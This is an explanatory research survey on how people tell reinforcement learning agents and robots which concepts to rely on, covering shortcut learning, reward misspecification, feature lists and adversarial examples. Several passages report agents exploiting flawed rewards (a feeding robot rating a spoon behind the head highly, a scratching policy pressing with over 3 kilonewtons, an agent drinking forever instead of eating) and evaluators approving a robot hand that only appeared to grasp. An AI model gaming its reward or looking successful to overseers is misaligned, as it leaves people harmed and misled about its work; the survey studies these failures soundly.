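# Interactive feedback for specifying which concepts a reinforcement learning agent should rely on

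## What it means for an agent to rely on a concept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trying things out and receiving a numerical score for the results. The agent might play a video game, drive a car or move a robot arm. It can earn high scores in training and still act on the wrong aspects of a scene, such as the colour of the background instead of the object its user asked for. Several research groups have built methods that let a user correct this during use by telling the agent which aspects of the scene should and should not affect its actions.

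In the standard description, the world is always in some state. The agent receives an observation of that state (such as camera images, joint angles, or a spoken instruction) and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total. Designers write the reward function by hand or fit it to evidence of what people want.

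In imitation learning, a person performs the task and the policy learns to produce the same actions in the same situations, without a reward function. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) notes that imitation needs no theory of how people choose, but it copies their mistakes and copes badly with new situations. Learning a reward function is an attempt to capture why a behaviour is good, which generalises better but requires a lot of data and some assumptions about the person. Much of the robot evidence on this subject comes from policies trained by imitation, but one can ask what a trained policy responds to regardless of how it was trained.

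*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that practised in the factory on ceramic and metal mugs. Its buyer takes it home and tells it "get my mug", but the mug is glass and the robot crashes. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters in use. The paper distinguishes shifts in the state, such as a new material or a cat on the table, from shifts in the reward, where the user wants something other than what the training rewarded. A robot that learned to fetch apples faces a reward shift if its owner says "get the fruit" and would be happy with an orange.

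### What the agent uses and what the user wants it to use

A feature is any function of what the agent observes, whether or not a person could name it. Examples include the brightness of one pixel and a weighted combination of ten thousand pixels. A concept is a feature that a person can name and recognise, such as a mug's material or its distance from a laptop. An agent relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its actions. A concept is task-relevant if it should affect the agent's actions given the user's goal, and task-irrelevant otherwise.

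An engineer could determine by experiment whether a policy relies on a concept, without consulting the user. But inspecting the network won't show whether the concept is relevant, because that depends on the user's goal. Bobu and colleagues make the same distinction by writing one function for the robot's representation of a task and another for the person's. They ask that the robot's representation capture everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant.

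Take an owner who regards the glass object as a perfectly good mug. Suppose also that the factory never put more than one mug on the table, so that the robot had no occasion to learn what "my" means. Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | The robot relies on it | The robot does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to this owner | Where the mug stands: the arm reaches to the right place | Whose mug it is: the arm takes the nearest one |
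| Irrelevant to this owner | The mug's material: ceramic works, glass ends in a crash | The colour of the wall: the arm moves the same way regardless |

Two of these four cases are errors, and they tend to occur together on real robots. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a large robot policy on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave the robot the second instruction with the camera in the first position, it carried out the first task. Camera position had become a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in training but does not define the task. Camera position and instruction always matched in training, so a policy that ignored the instruction and used the camera position would do as well as one that used the instruction.

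Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran the same kind of crossed test on a two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right as instructed. In training, "left" always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and "right" with a green cup and a bare table. One of their models succeeded every time on those pairings. When the researchers swapped the cues, it failed every trial, each time attempting the task that matched the cues instead of the instruction.

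With cup colour as the only cue, the same model was right in 57.5% of swapped trials and followed the colour in 17.5%. In the remaining 25% it did neither, compared with a failure rate of 5% on the familiar pairings. So a change of colour can apparently disrupt a robot's behaviour without making it do the other task. Reliance, as defined above, covers both kinds of failure, while a count of shortcuts would miss the trials in which the robot did neither task.

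A second owner might look at the glass object and see a cup. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility, and it is why they built a method that asks users about altered scenes. For this owner, material is relevant, and "get my mug" means leaving the glass object where it is. Material therefore moves up a row in the table, even though the policy has not changed. An agent can rely on a relevant concept and still respond to it badly, as this robot does when it crashes into the furniture instead of leaving the cup alone.

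People do differ this much over ordinary words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when asked again, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. The researchers estimate that people use at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a common noun's meaning, and they found that people expect more agreement than there is. They tested nouns for animals and politicians, not kitchenware, but they cite older work by Labov, who found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* reports that, within most of the eight everyday categories it covers, subgroups of people differed in which criteria they used for membership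 as well as in how strictly they applied them.

### A formula for reliance

The definition of reliance turns into a measurement almost as it stands. Take a situation $o$ from those the agent meets in use, pick a new value $v$ for the concept $c$, and write $o_{c \leftarrow v}$ for the same situation with $c$ changed to $v$ and everything else fixed. The reliance of policy $\pi$ on $c$ is then

$$R_\pi(c) = \Pr_{o,\,v}\big[\,\pi(o_{c \leftarrow v}) \neq \pi(o)\,\big],$$

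the probability that the action changes when the concept does. If someone turns the mug from ceramic to glass in 100 kitchen scenes and the arm acts differently in 60 of them, reliance on material is 0.6.

For an irrelevant concept, the target is zero. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization (2025)* states the same ideal as $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $a$ is the action, $u$ is what the action should depend on (such as an object's shape and pose) and $v$ is what it should not depend on (such as a background texture). The equation takes the sorting into $u$ and $v$ as given, but for the glass mug only the owner can do that sorting.

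Robot actions are continuous, so deciding whether two actions differ requires a threshold. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, blurred one object at a time in the robot's camera image, sampled the policy's planned movements with and without the blur, and averaged the distance between them. Averaging matters because many policies are partly random and vary slightly on the same image. They counted the policy as sensitive to an object if the average distance exceeded 2 millimetres. For patches of background, they used random noise instead of blur and a threshold of 1 millimetre.

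A separate model classified which regions were irrelevant to the task, and the system edited out only those that were also influential. In one illustrated run, it removed a towel, an orange and a donut, and the robot put the carrot on the plate as instructed. A variant that skipped the sensitivity test also erased a knife and a cup, and failed. Image editing is imperfect, so erasing objects that weren't influencing the policy can do harm.

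A similar formula for image classifiers appears in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019). It defines a concept's effect as the classifier's average output with the concept present minus its average output with the concept absent, everything else being equal. Because this average is signed, opposite effects can cancel, and the result can be zero even when an agent relies on the concept. If glass makes a robot's arm swing left in half the scenes and right in the other half, its average effect on direction is zero even though it changed the action every time. *CEBaB* (2022), which concerns language models, also defines the effect for a single case with its circumstances fixed. This is the quantity to use when explaining a particular event, such as a robot's crash.

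Training data alone does not show which concepts a model relies on. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough data, the network ignored colour, so swapping the colours did not change its predictions. A popular correlation-based explanation method still gave colour a score of 1.0. Gerigk and colleagues found that reliance also depends on the model. They trained policies on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle. When a task was paired with the other task's camera angle, one policy followed the viewpoint in 99% of trials and another in none.

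The formula has some difficulties. Its result depends on which values are tried. Swapping ceramic for metal, both familiar from the factory, may show no reliance on material, while swapping it for glass shows a great deal. The formula also assumes that a concept can change alone. Goyal and colleagues concede that this may fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Real glass differs from ceramic in transparency, weight and grip at once. The edit also has to match the concept being tested. *VLA-Trace (2026)* replaces whole image regions, such as the target object or the robot's gripper, with a coarse mosaic to test whether a policy needs the regions it attends to. This is a fair test of whether the robot needs to see the mug, but it cannot separate the effect of the mug's colour from that of its shape.

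### What other kinds of feedback leave open

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the kinds of feedback along nine dimensions. The dimension that matters most here is whether the feedback concerns an instance of behaviour or a feature of it. The mug's owner could give the crash one point out of five (a score), say that the second of two attempts was better (a comparison), tell the robot at a particular moment to move left (action advice), or guide the arm to the mug herself (a demonstration). All four concern particular instances of behaviour, whereas "Treat glass like ceramic" concerns a feature and applies even in kitchens that neither she nor the robot has seen.

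The trouble with the first four is that many explanations fit the same feedback. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$ and feature totals $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ for two attempts. Preferring $B$ then tells the learner, mistakes aside, only that

$$w \cdot \big(f(B) - f(A)\big) > 0.$$

If $B$ kept the mug upright and stayed clear of the laptop while $A$ did neither, and each difference counts as 1, then the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all fit. So does (2, −1), which describes an owner who wants the mug upright but prefers it near her laptop.

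Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, make the same point about demonstrations. In their example, a person shows a robot a curved path for handing over a coffee mug. She may want the mug near her, away from the laptop, or both, or she may just like curves. Each of their simulated users can favor, disfavor or ignore each of five features. Excluding the user who ignores all five leaves $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. Hwang and colleagues note that a comparison gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one preference among 242 equally likely ones takes at least eight comparisons. This number is small, but it depends on the robot already having the right five features, and on someone having chosen attempts in which those features vary separately.

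More training data does not show an agent which of two concepts to rely on if the concepts always vary together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a reward function for a simulated feeding robot, trained on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot that maximised it fed the patient successfully only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot that maximised the true reward. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances from spoon to mouth rise and fall together. The learned reward used the signed distance, so it rated a spoon behind the patient's head above one at the lips. More comparisons of frontal approaches would not have shown which distance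 matters, but a single comment from a person might have.

Hwang and colleagues use such remarks to learn a reward. Given "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter, here the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. During training, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers in turn and penalises any change in the reward, in effect using the reliance test as a training signal. It needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that learn rewards from language. Remarks can also be ambiguous. If the user says only "stay away", she might mean from the laptop, the table or herself. The language model then compares her demonstration with the shortest path to infer what she was steering around, and if there were several such things, it returns every reading that fits.

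## Why people struggle to list the relevant features in advance

A remark such as "stay away from the laptop" takes a moment to make, but users may struggle to give all such remarks before the robot starts work. Peng and colleagues tried something close to this in a pilot study, before they tested whether altered scenes help. Five people each watched a simulated robot arm fail at five tasks of the form "put this object on that one". For each task, they picked out the relevant concepts from among the objects' shapes and colours. None of the five chose the right set more often than chance would predict.

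In the debrief, two users said they had included too much, which Peng and colleagues call over-specification. For example, in "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", the relevant concepts are the shapes of the object to pick up and the object to put it on, but these users also added both colours. They could not tell which concepts would affect the robot's behaviour, so they included everything.

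The other three users left out relevant features. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they marked the goal's colour as relevant but not its shape. The goal in the scene they saw was a pan, and they did not consider that it might be a different object in another scene.

Both errors would harm the robot's performance. Peng and colleagues retrain the robot on copies of a demonstration, varying the irrelevant concepts so that it learns to ignore them. If a user marks the flower's colour as relevant, the copies never vary it, and the robot may keep failing with flowers of unfamiliar colours. If a user leaves out the goal's shape, the robot learns to ignore shape and may put the object on a blue bowl.

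The users who added colours seem to have listed what might affect the robot (reliance) instead of what should affect it (relevance). The study may have encouraged this, since Peng and colleagues describe the pilot as a test both of naming the relevant concepts and of finding out why the policy failed. The users who left out shape had instead failed to think through their own instruction, and information about the network would not have corrected that.

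Each of these tasks involves four concepts, the shape and colour of each of two objects. Each concept can be in the set or out of it, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible sets. Both correct sets contain only two concepts, so the length of the list was not the difficulty. Someone choosing uniformly at random among the 16 sets would be right once in 16 tries on average, so 25 such guesses would typically include one or two correct sets.

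The pilot is decent evidence that both errors occur but weak evidence of how common they are, partly because it had only five participants. Even if 45% of all users could do the task reliably, a random sample of five would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Scoring whole sets is also strict. A user who judged each of the four concepts correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 41% of the time.

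### Recalling and recognising

Decision researchers have studied larger groups of people making lists, though not for robots. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched these to what they had written. On average, the 62 students who completed the task properly had already listed 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. When the students ranked the objectives, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their original lists.

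More time did not fix this. In another of the experiments, 28 students who were about to choose a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the ones they had missed at an average of 6.8 on a nine-point scale, against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of.

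Bond and colleagues tested whether people would agree with whatever appeared on a ready-made list. They added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it received an average rating of only 2.9. They also found that students had been generous in matching their own items to the master list, which made the unaided lists look more complete than they were.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) identified two reasons people leave out relevant objectives: they do not consider a broad enough range, and they do not think deeply enough within the range they do consider. In the experiments in their paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, people wrote longer lists of equal quality when they were given the names of categories, and also when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing.

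People know more about what they want than they can list on demand, and prompts help them recall some of what they leave out. But the users in Peng's study were shown the concepts and still made mistakes. To recognise that the goal's shape matters, a person has to picture a goal other than a pan, and seeing the word "shape" on a menu may not bring one to mind.

### What an incomplete list costs

Suppose a robot's reward depends on the state $s$ only through a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as how upright the cup is and how high the hand is above the table. The reward is then $r_\theta(\phi(s))$, where learning adjusts the parameters $\theta$. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that any finite list truncates an infinite collection of possible features. No setting of the parameters can make up for a feature that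 is missing, because

$$\phi(s) = \phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; r_\theta(\phi(s)) = r_\theta(\phi(s')) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The feature list fixes the robot's hypothesis space, meaning the set of goals it can represent. For example, a robot arm might hold a cup equally upright and equally high in two positions, one directly above a laptop and one a metre to the side. If no feature on the list differs between the two positions, the robot has to value them equally, however many demonstrations its owner gives. Replacing a weighted sum of the features with a large neural network would not help, because the network would receive the same inputs.

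A robot may rely on a listed feature in place of a missing one. If the laptop always sits at the left end of the table, the robot can learn to keep right and appear to have learned to avoid the laptop. This shortcut, like the one that misled the robots with the coloured cups, can fail when someone moves the laptop.

The truncation argument shows that a missing feature has no direct influence on the reward, but not how much harm follows. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works this out for a simplified world in which a person cares about $L$ attributes and wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. If the robot optimises until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the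 robot could still improve its objective by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an included one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The resource limit is that the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 for each and a total of 20. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The system then drives those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rose at first and fell as optimisation went on, so early results would have looked encouraging.

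Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the loss from omitting an attribute is not always large. It can be arbitrarily large if the missing attribute can fall far enough and if keeping the person's utility above any given level confines every attribute to a bounded range, so that no abundance of one attribute makes up for an unlimited loss of another. They also assume that the person values every attribute and that all the attributes compete. Leaving out the colour of the wall does a mug's owner no harm, but leaving out the distance to the laptop could harm her considerably if the robot's reward favours short paths and the shortest one runs over the keyboard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the robot can produce value for a person who can change the objective at intervals, even on pessimistic assumptions about how it behaves in between. This is a theoretical reason for collecting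 information about relevant features during use.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses a benchmark to compare systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the results. One resulting policy, for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. According to the paper, task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave out much of how to achieve it. Few people asking a robot to scratch an itch would think to add that it must not crush the arm.

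The same work includes simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Two of the authors watched videos of the policies and rated how natural the movement looked. Of their 73 ratings, 70 were the lowest possible, all with high confidence. Anyone can see that a backwards hop is wrong, but it would be laborious to write down everything that separates it from a walk.

### Learning from raw observations instead

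A neural network could learn the reward directly from everything the robot observes, without a list of features. In principle this leaves nothing out, but Bobu and colleagues explain that it makes demonstrations more ambiguous. When more numbers describe each state, more reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and it takes more data to tell them apart. These functions lead to different actions in situations far from those demonstrated, and nothing ensures that the network has learned the right one.

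Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulate a robot arm carrying a coffee cup across a table. Each path has 21 points, and 109 numbers describe each point, for a total of 2,289. The researchers' own list has only four features: the distances from the laptop, from the table and from a nearby person, and how upright the cup is. Ten demonstrations are informative when there are four weights to find, but they barely constrain a flexible function of 109 inputs.

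A robot given a short list of features can learn from few examples, but the list may leave out something the owner cares about. Learning from raw observations avoids this problem but takes far more data than one owner will provide. Bobu and colleagues propose that people teach the robot each missing feature separately, before it learns how much weight to give the features. This keeps the list short and lets it grow, though somebody still has to notice that a feature is missing.

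### When the person is wrong about the situation

A person can list every relevant feature and still write the wrong reward if they have a false belief about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has confused the two. She writes a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, so the robot presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

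Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward human-sufficient if the person believes that every policy it could produce would meet her expectations. They call it misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the real environment violates one of those expectations. They prove that in some cases every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. This is true for the supervisor, who would reject any reward that leads to the safe state because it favours the switch she thinks is dangerous. Methods that search for her one "true" reward will therefore fail, because she has a fixed expectation about where the robot ends up, not a fixed reward.

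The example depends on rewards being attached to actions. The robot cannot act once it has reached an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If she could reward being in the safe state, her confusion would be harmless, since the same reward would be correct whichever switch led there. The result therefore applies most clearly to people who specify actions, since someone who lists outcomes avoids this problem, provided the robot can detect them.

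False beliefs can also lead people to leave features off their lists. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may not bother to rule out states they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. Peng's users similarly assumed that the goal would always be a pan.

A person can also misjudge what the robot has just done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

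Lang and Forré propose to model what the evaluator believed. In their model, a person values behaviour through a set of features. Feature $i$ is present in behaviour $\xi$ to the extent $\lambda_i(\xi)$ and is worth $R_i$ to her, so the true value of the behaviour is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, R_i.$$

But she sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and believes that feature $i$ is present to the extent $\epsilon_i(o)$. Her rating is therefore

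$$G_O(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i.$$

When the hand is in front of the ball, the true value of "grasping" is 0, but she believes it is 1. A learner given only what happened concludes that she likes hands in front of balls. If it is also given $\epsilon$, it can attribute her approval to grasping.

Ratings may still leave the value of individual features ambiguous. If an evaluator believes that every grasp she sees is followed by a lift, her ratings show only the combined value of the two, so they don't determine whether a robot should grasp when it can do so without lifting. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. The work is theoretical, with no experiments on people, and it still depends on the evaluator's own set of features, which Lang and Forré acknowledge nobody has explicitly specified.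 They suggest using the internal features of a large pretrained model, provided that the person's features can be recovered as weighted sums of the model's.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives some idea of how often such misjudgements might occur. The two raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed the task correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on patient-care tasks, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The paper attributes the lower correlations to quantities that are hard to see on video, such as the force of a contact. But the benchmark's humanoid scores were easy to exploit, so some of the disagreement probably reflects flaws in the scores rather than errors by the raters.

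### Tasks where a short list is enough

Bobu and colleagues claim that for most real-world tasks, it is impossible to know and specify every feature that might matter in advance. The way professionals design rewards is consistent with this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors described how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams had written down a weighted sum of attributes, then adjusted the weights or revised the attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues observe that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but new scenarios then break it. They recommend that an agent treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer was thinking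 of.

A task that takes several attempts is still possible, however, and for some tasks a complete list of features is easy to write. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid containing food and water. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, and the researchers supplied this complete list. Each participant had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of the two features. One simple correct answer was 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every learning algorithm on offer could learn from it.

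Even so, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. Participants who failed had usually ranked the four conditions from best to worst and forgotten that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and −1 for being both. This ranking is reasonable, but the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, so it does best by never looking for food.

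This result suggests that people can list the relevant features in advance, at least for small closed tasks. It also shows that the right list does not guarantee the right behaviour. The participants were mostly graduate students and the task was a toy problem, but specification should be easiest in toy problems.

Merker and colleagues found a similar gap with a real robot arm. They told 12 participants all four objectives of the coffee-cup task and reminded them before each condition. The participants then gave demonstrations to correct a robot that had learned too little about one of the four. The reward the robot learned got slightly worse when it only asked for more demonstrations (by 0.018, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible outcomes) and when it first showed participants what it had learned so far (by 0.016). The reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected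 feature. These changes are small, and in the last condition the learner also gave extra weight to the named feature, so better demonstrations may not account for all of the gain. Still, the participants knew all four objectives but needed to be told which one to attend to, because they did not learn this from watching the robot.

In a simulated version with eight candidate features, Merker and colleagues had a language model discard those that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distances to an apple and a fork. The model filters a list that someone has already written. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should resolve its uncertainty about neglected features, also assumes an initial set of candidates. Peng and colleagues assume that they know in advance which kinds of concept can vary, but not which values will occur. In all three, the user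 sorts or clarifies features that somebody else has thought of, and the robot cannot ask about a feature that is missing from the list.

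## What adversarial examples show about features nobody would list

A user can list only the features she can name, but neural networks also respond to patterns that have no name. The best evidence for this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but an image classifier labelled the altered photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

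An attacker finds such a pattern by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the wrong answer's score, then shifting every pixel slightly in that direction and repeating. These shifts add up. Suppose a network sums the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by about 31. Shifting each number up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the sum by about 0.55, because most of the shifts cancel out. A network can therefore be easy to fool with chosen shifts even if random noise barely affects it.

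Buckner recounts that many adversarial examples designed to fool one network also fooled networks that other people had trained separately, often producing the same wrong label. Researchers had at first expected each example to fool only its target. These shared errors would be unlikely if they came from each network's own accidental flaws.

### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks have learned the same real patterns from the data. Their features range from the furriness of an animal to a faint texture spread across the whole image, each measured as a number. Consider a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and rescale every feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

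$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make, out of a permitted set $\Delta(x)$ of small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. For example, an attacker might be able to lower the correlation of a faint texture from 0.3 to −0.2, but that of furriness only from 0.6 to 0.5.

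Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two. In the simplest case, a classifier adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big].$$

Each feature enters this expression only through its usefulness. A texture and a visible shape that each have a correlation of 0.3 count equally, even though a person could see only the shape. Adversarial training changes the expression by replacing the training images with their worst permitted alterations before each update, so relying on a feature that an attacker can reverse increases the loss.

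### Two experiments on altered training sets

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a robust classifier adversarially. For each training image, they then took a different image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust classifier's last internal layer gave almost the same output for it as for the original. The new image therefore contained the features that the robust classifier used, and they gave it the original's label. Any other features came from an unrelated picture and did not predict that label. They then trained a new classifier on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary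 classifier in place of the robust one.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the normal test images and on the same images after an attack. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| How the classifier was trained | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
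|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, still well below the accuracy from adversarial training. The gap exists partly because normal photographs differ from the robustified images used to train the new classifier. Under the same attack, the classifier scored 62% on robustified images it had not seen.

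The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training image and altered the image slightly (by at most 0.5) until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They then trained a fresh classifier on the altered images with the new labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so that every image labelled "dog" looked to a person like a deer.

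Ilyas and colleagues tested the new classifiers on normal, correctly labelled photographs. The one trained on random labels was right 63.3% of the time and the one trained on shifted labels 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%. On a larger collection of photographs in nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The shifted-label result is more convincing because the visible evidence in that training set is strong and always points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that learned from it would call every deer a dog. With random labels, the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the new label, and a commentator, Gabriel Goh, did find a small effect of this kind.

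A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to alter the images toward the shifted labels, the altered images contained few non-robust features that matched their new labels. A classifier trained on them labeled only 5.8% of normal photographs correctly and gave the shifted label for 65.5%, calling a deer a dog, for example. The classifier trained on the original version gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had apparently learned more from patterns people can't see than from the animals in the pictures.

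These results also suggest why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images, as one would expect if those designs pick up the same non-robust features.

### Are these features real?

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies. One comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the second classifier was only copying the first through the labels the first had assigned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment works across different network designs, so the second classifier cannot be copying the first one's weights and must be picking up features, as they had claimed.

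Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that would fool one target network but not ten others trained on the same task. These alterations fooled the target 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas alterations made by the standard method fooled a new network 82.5% of the time. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A classifier trained on images altered by the standard method labeled 33.2% of normal photographs correctly. When trained on images with his alterations, the classifier labeled only 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label 70.8% of the time.

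He also built a task with only one obvious feature to learn, whether an image is black or white. The pixels have slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a large network until it had memorised the 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels. An attacker could then change its answer on almost every test image by shifting the pixels by 0.01. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the errors.

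Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and account for part of the vulnerability, and had acknowledged in their paper that other causes are possible. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their explanation of transfer, since the examples from which a network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. One can construct a feature by adding to furriness a quantity that is zero on every natural image but large on certain slightly altered ones. This feature predicts the label exactly as well as furriness does, and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. One can do this with any robust feature, so non-robust features exist in every dataset by definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows similar unintended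 combinations. Their shifted-label experiment is better evidence, because a network could not have learned to recognise normal photographs from a quantity that is zero on all of them.

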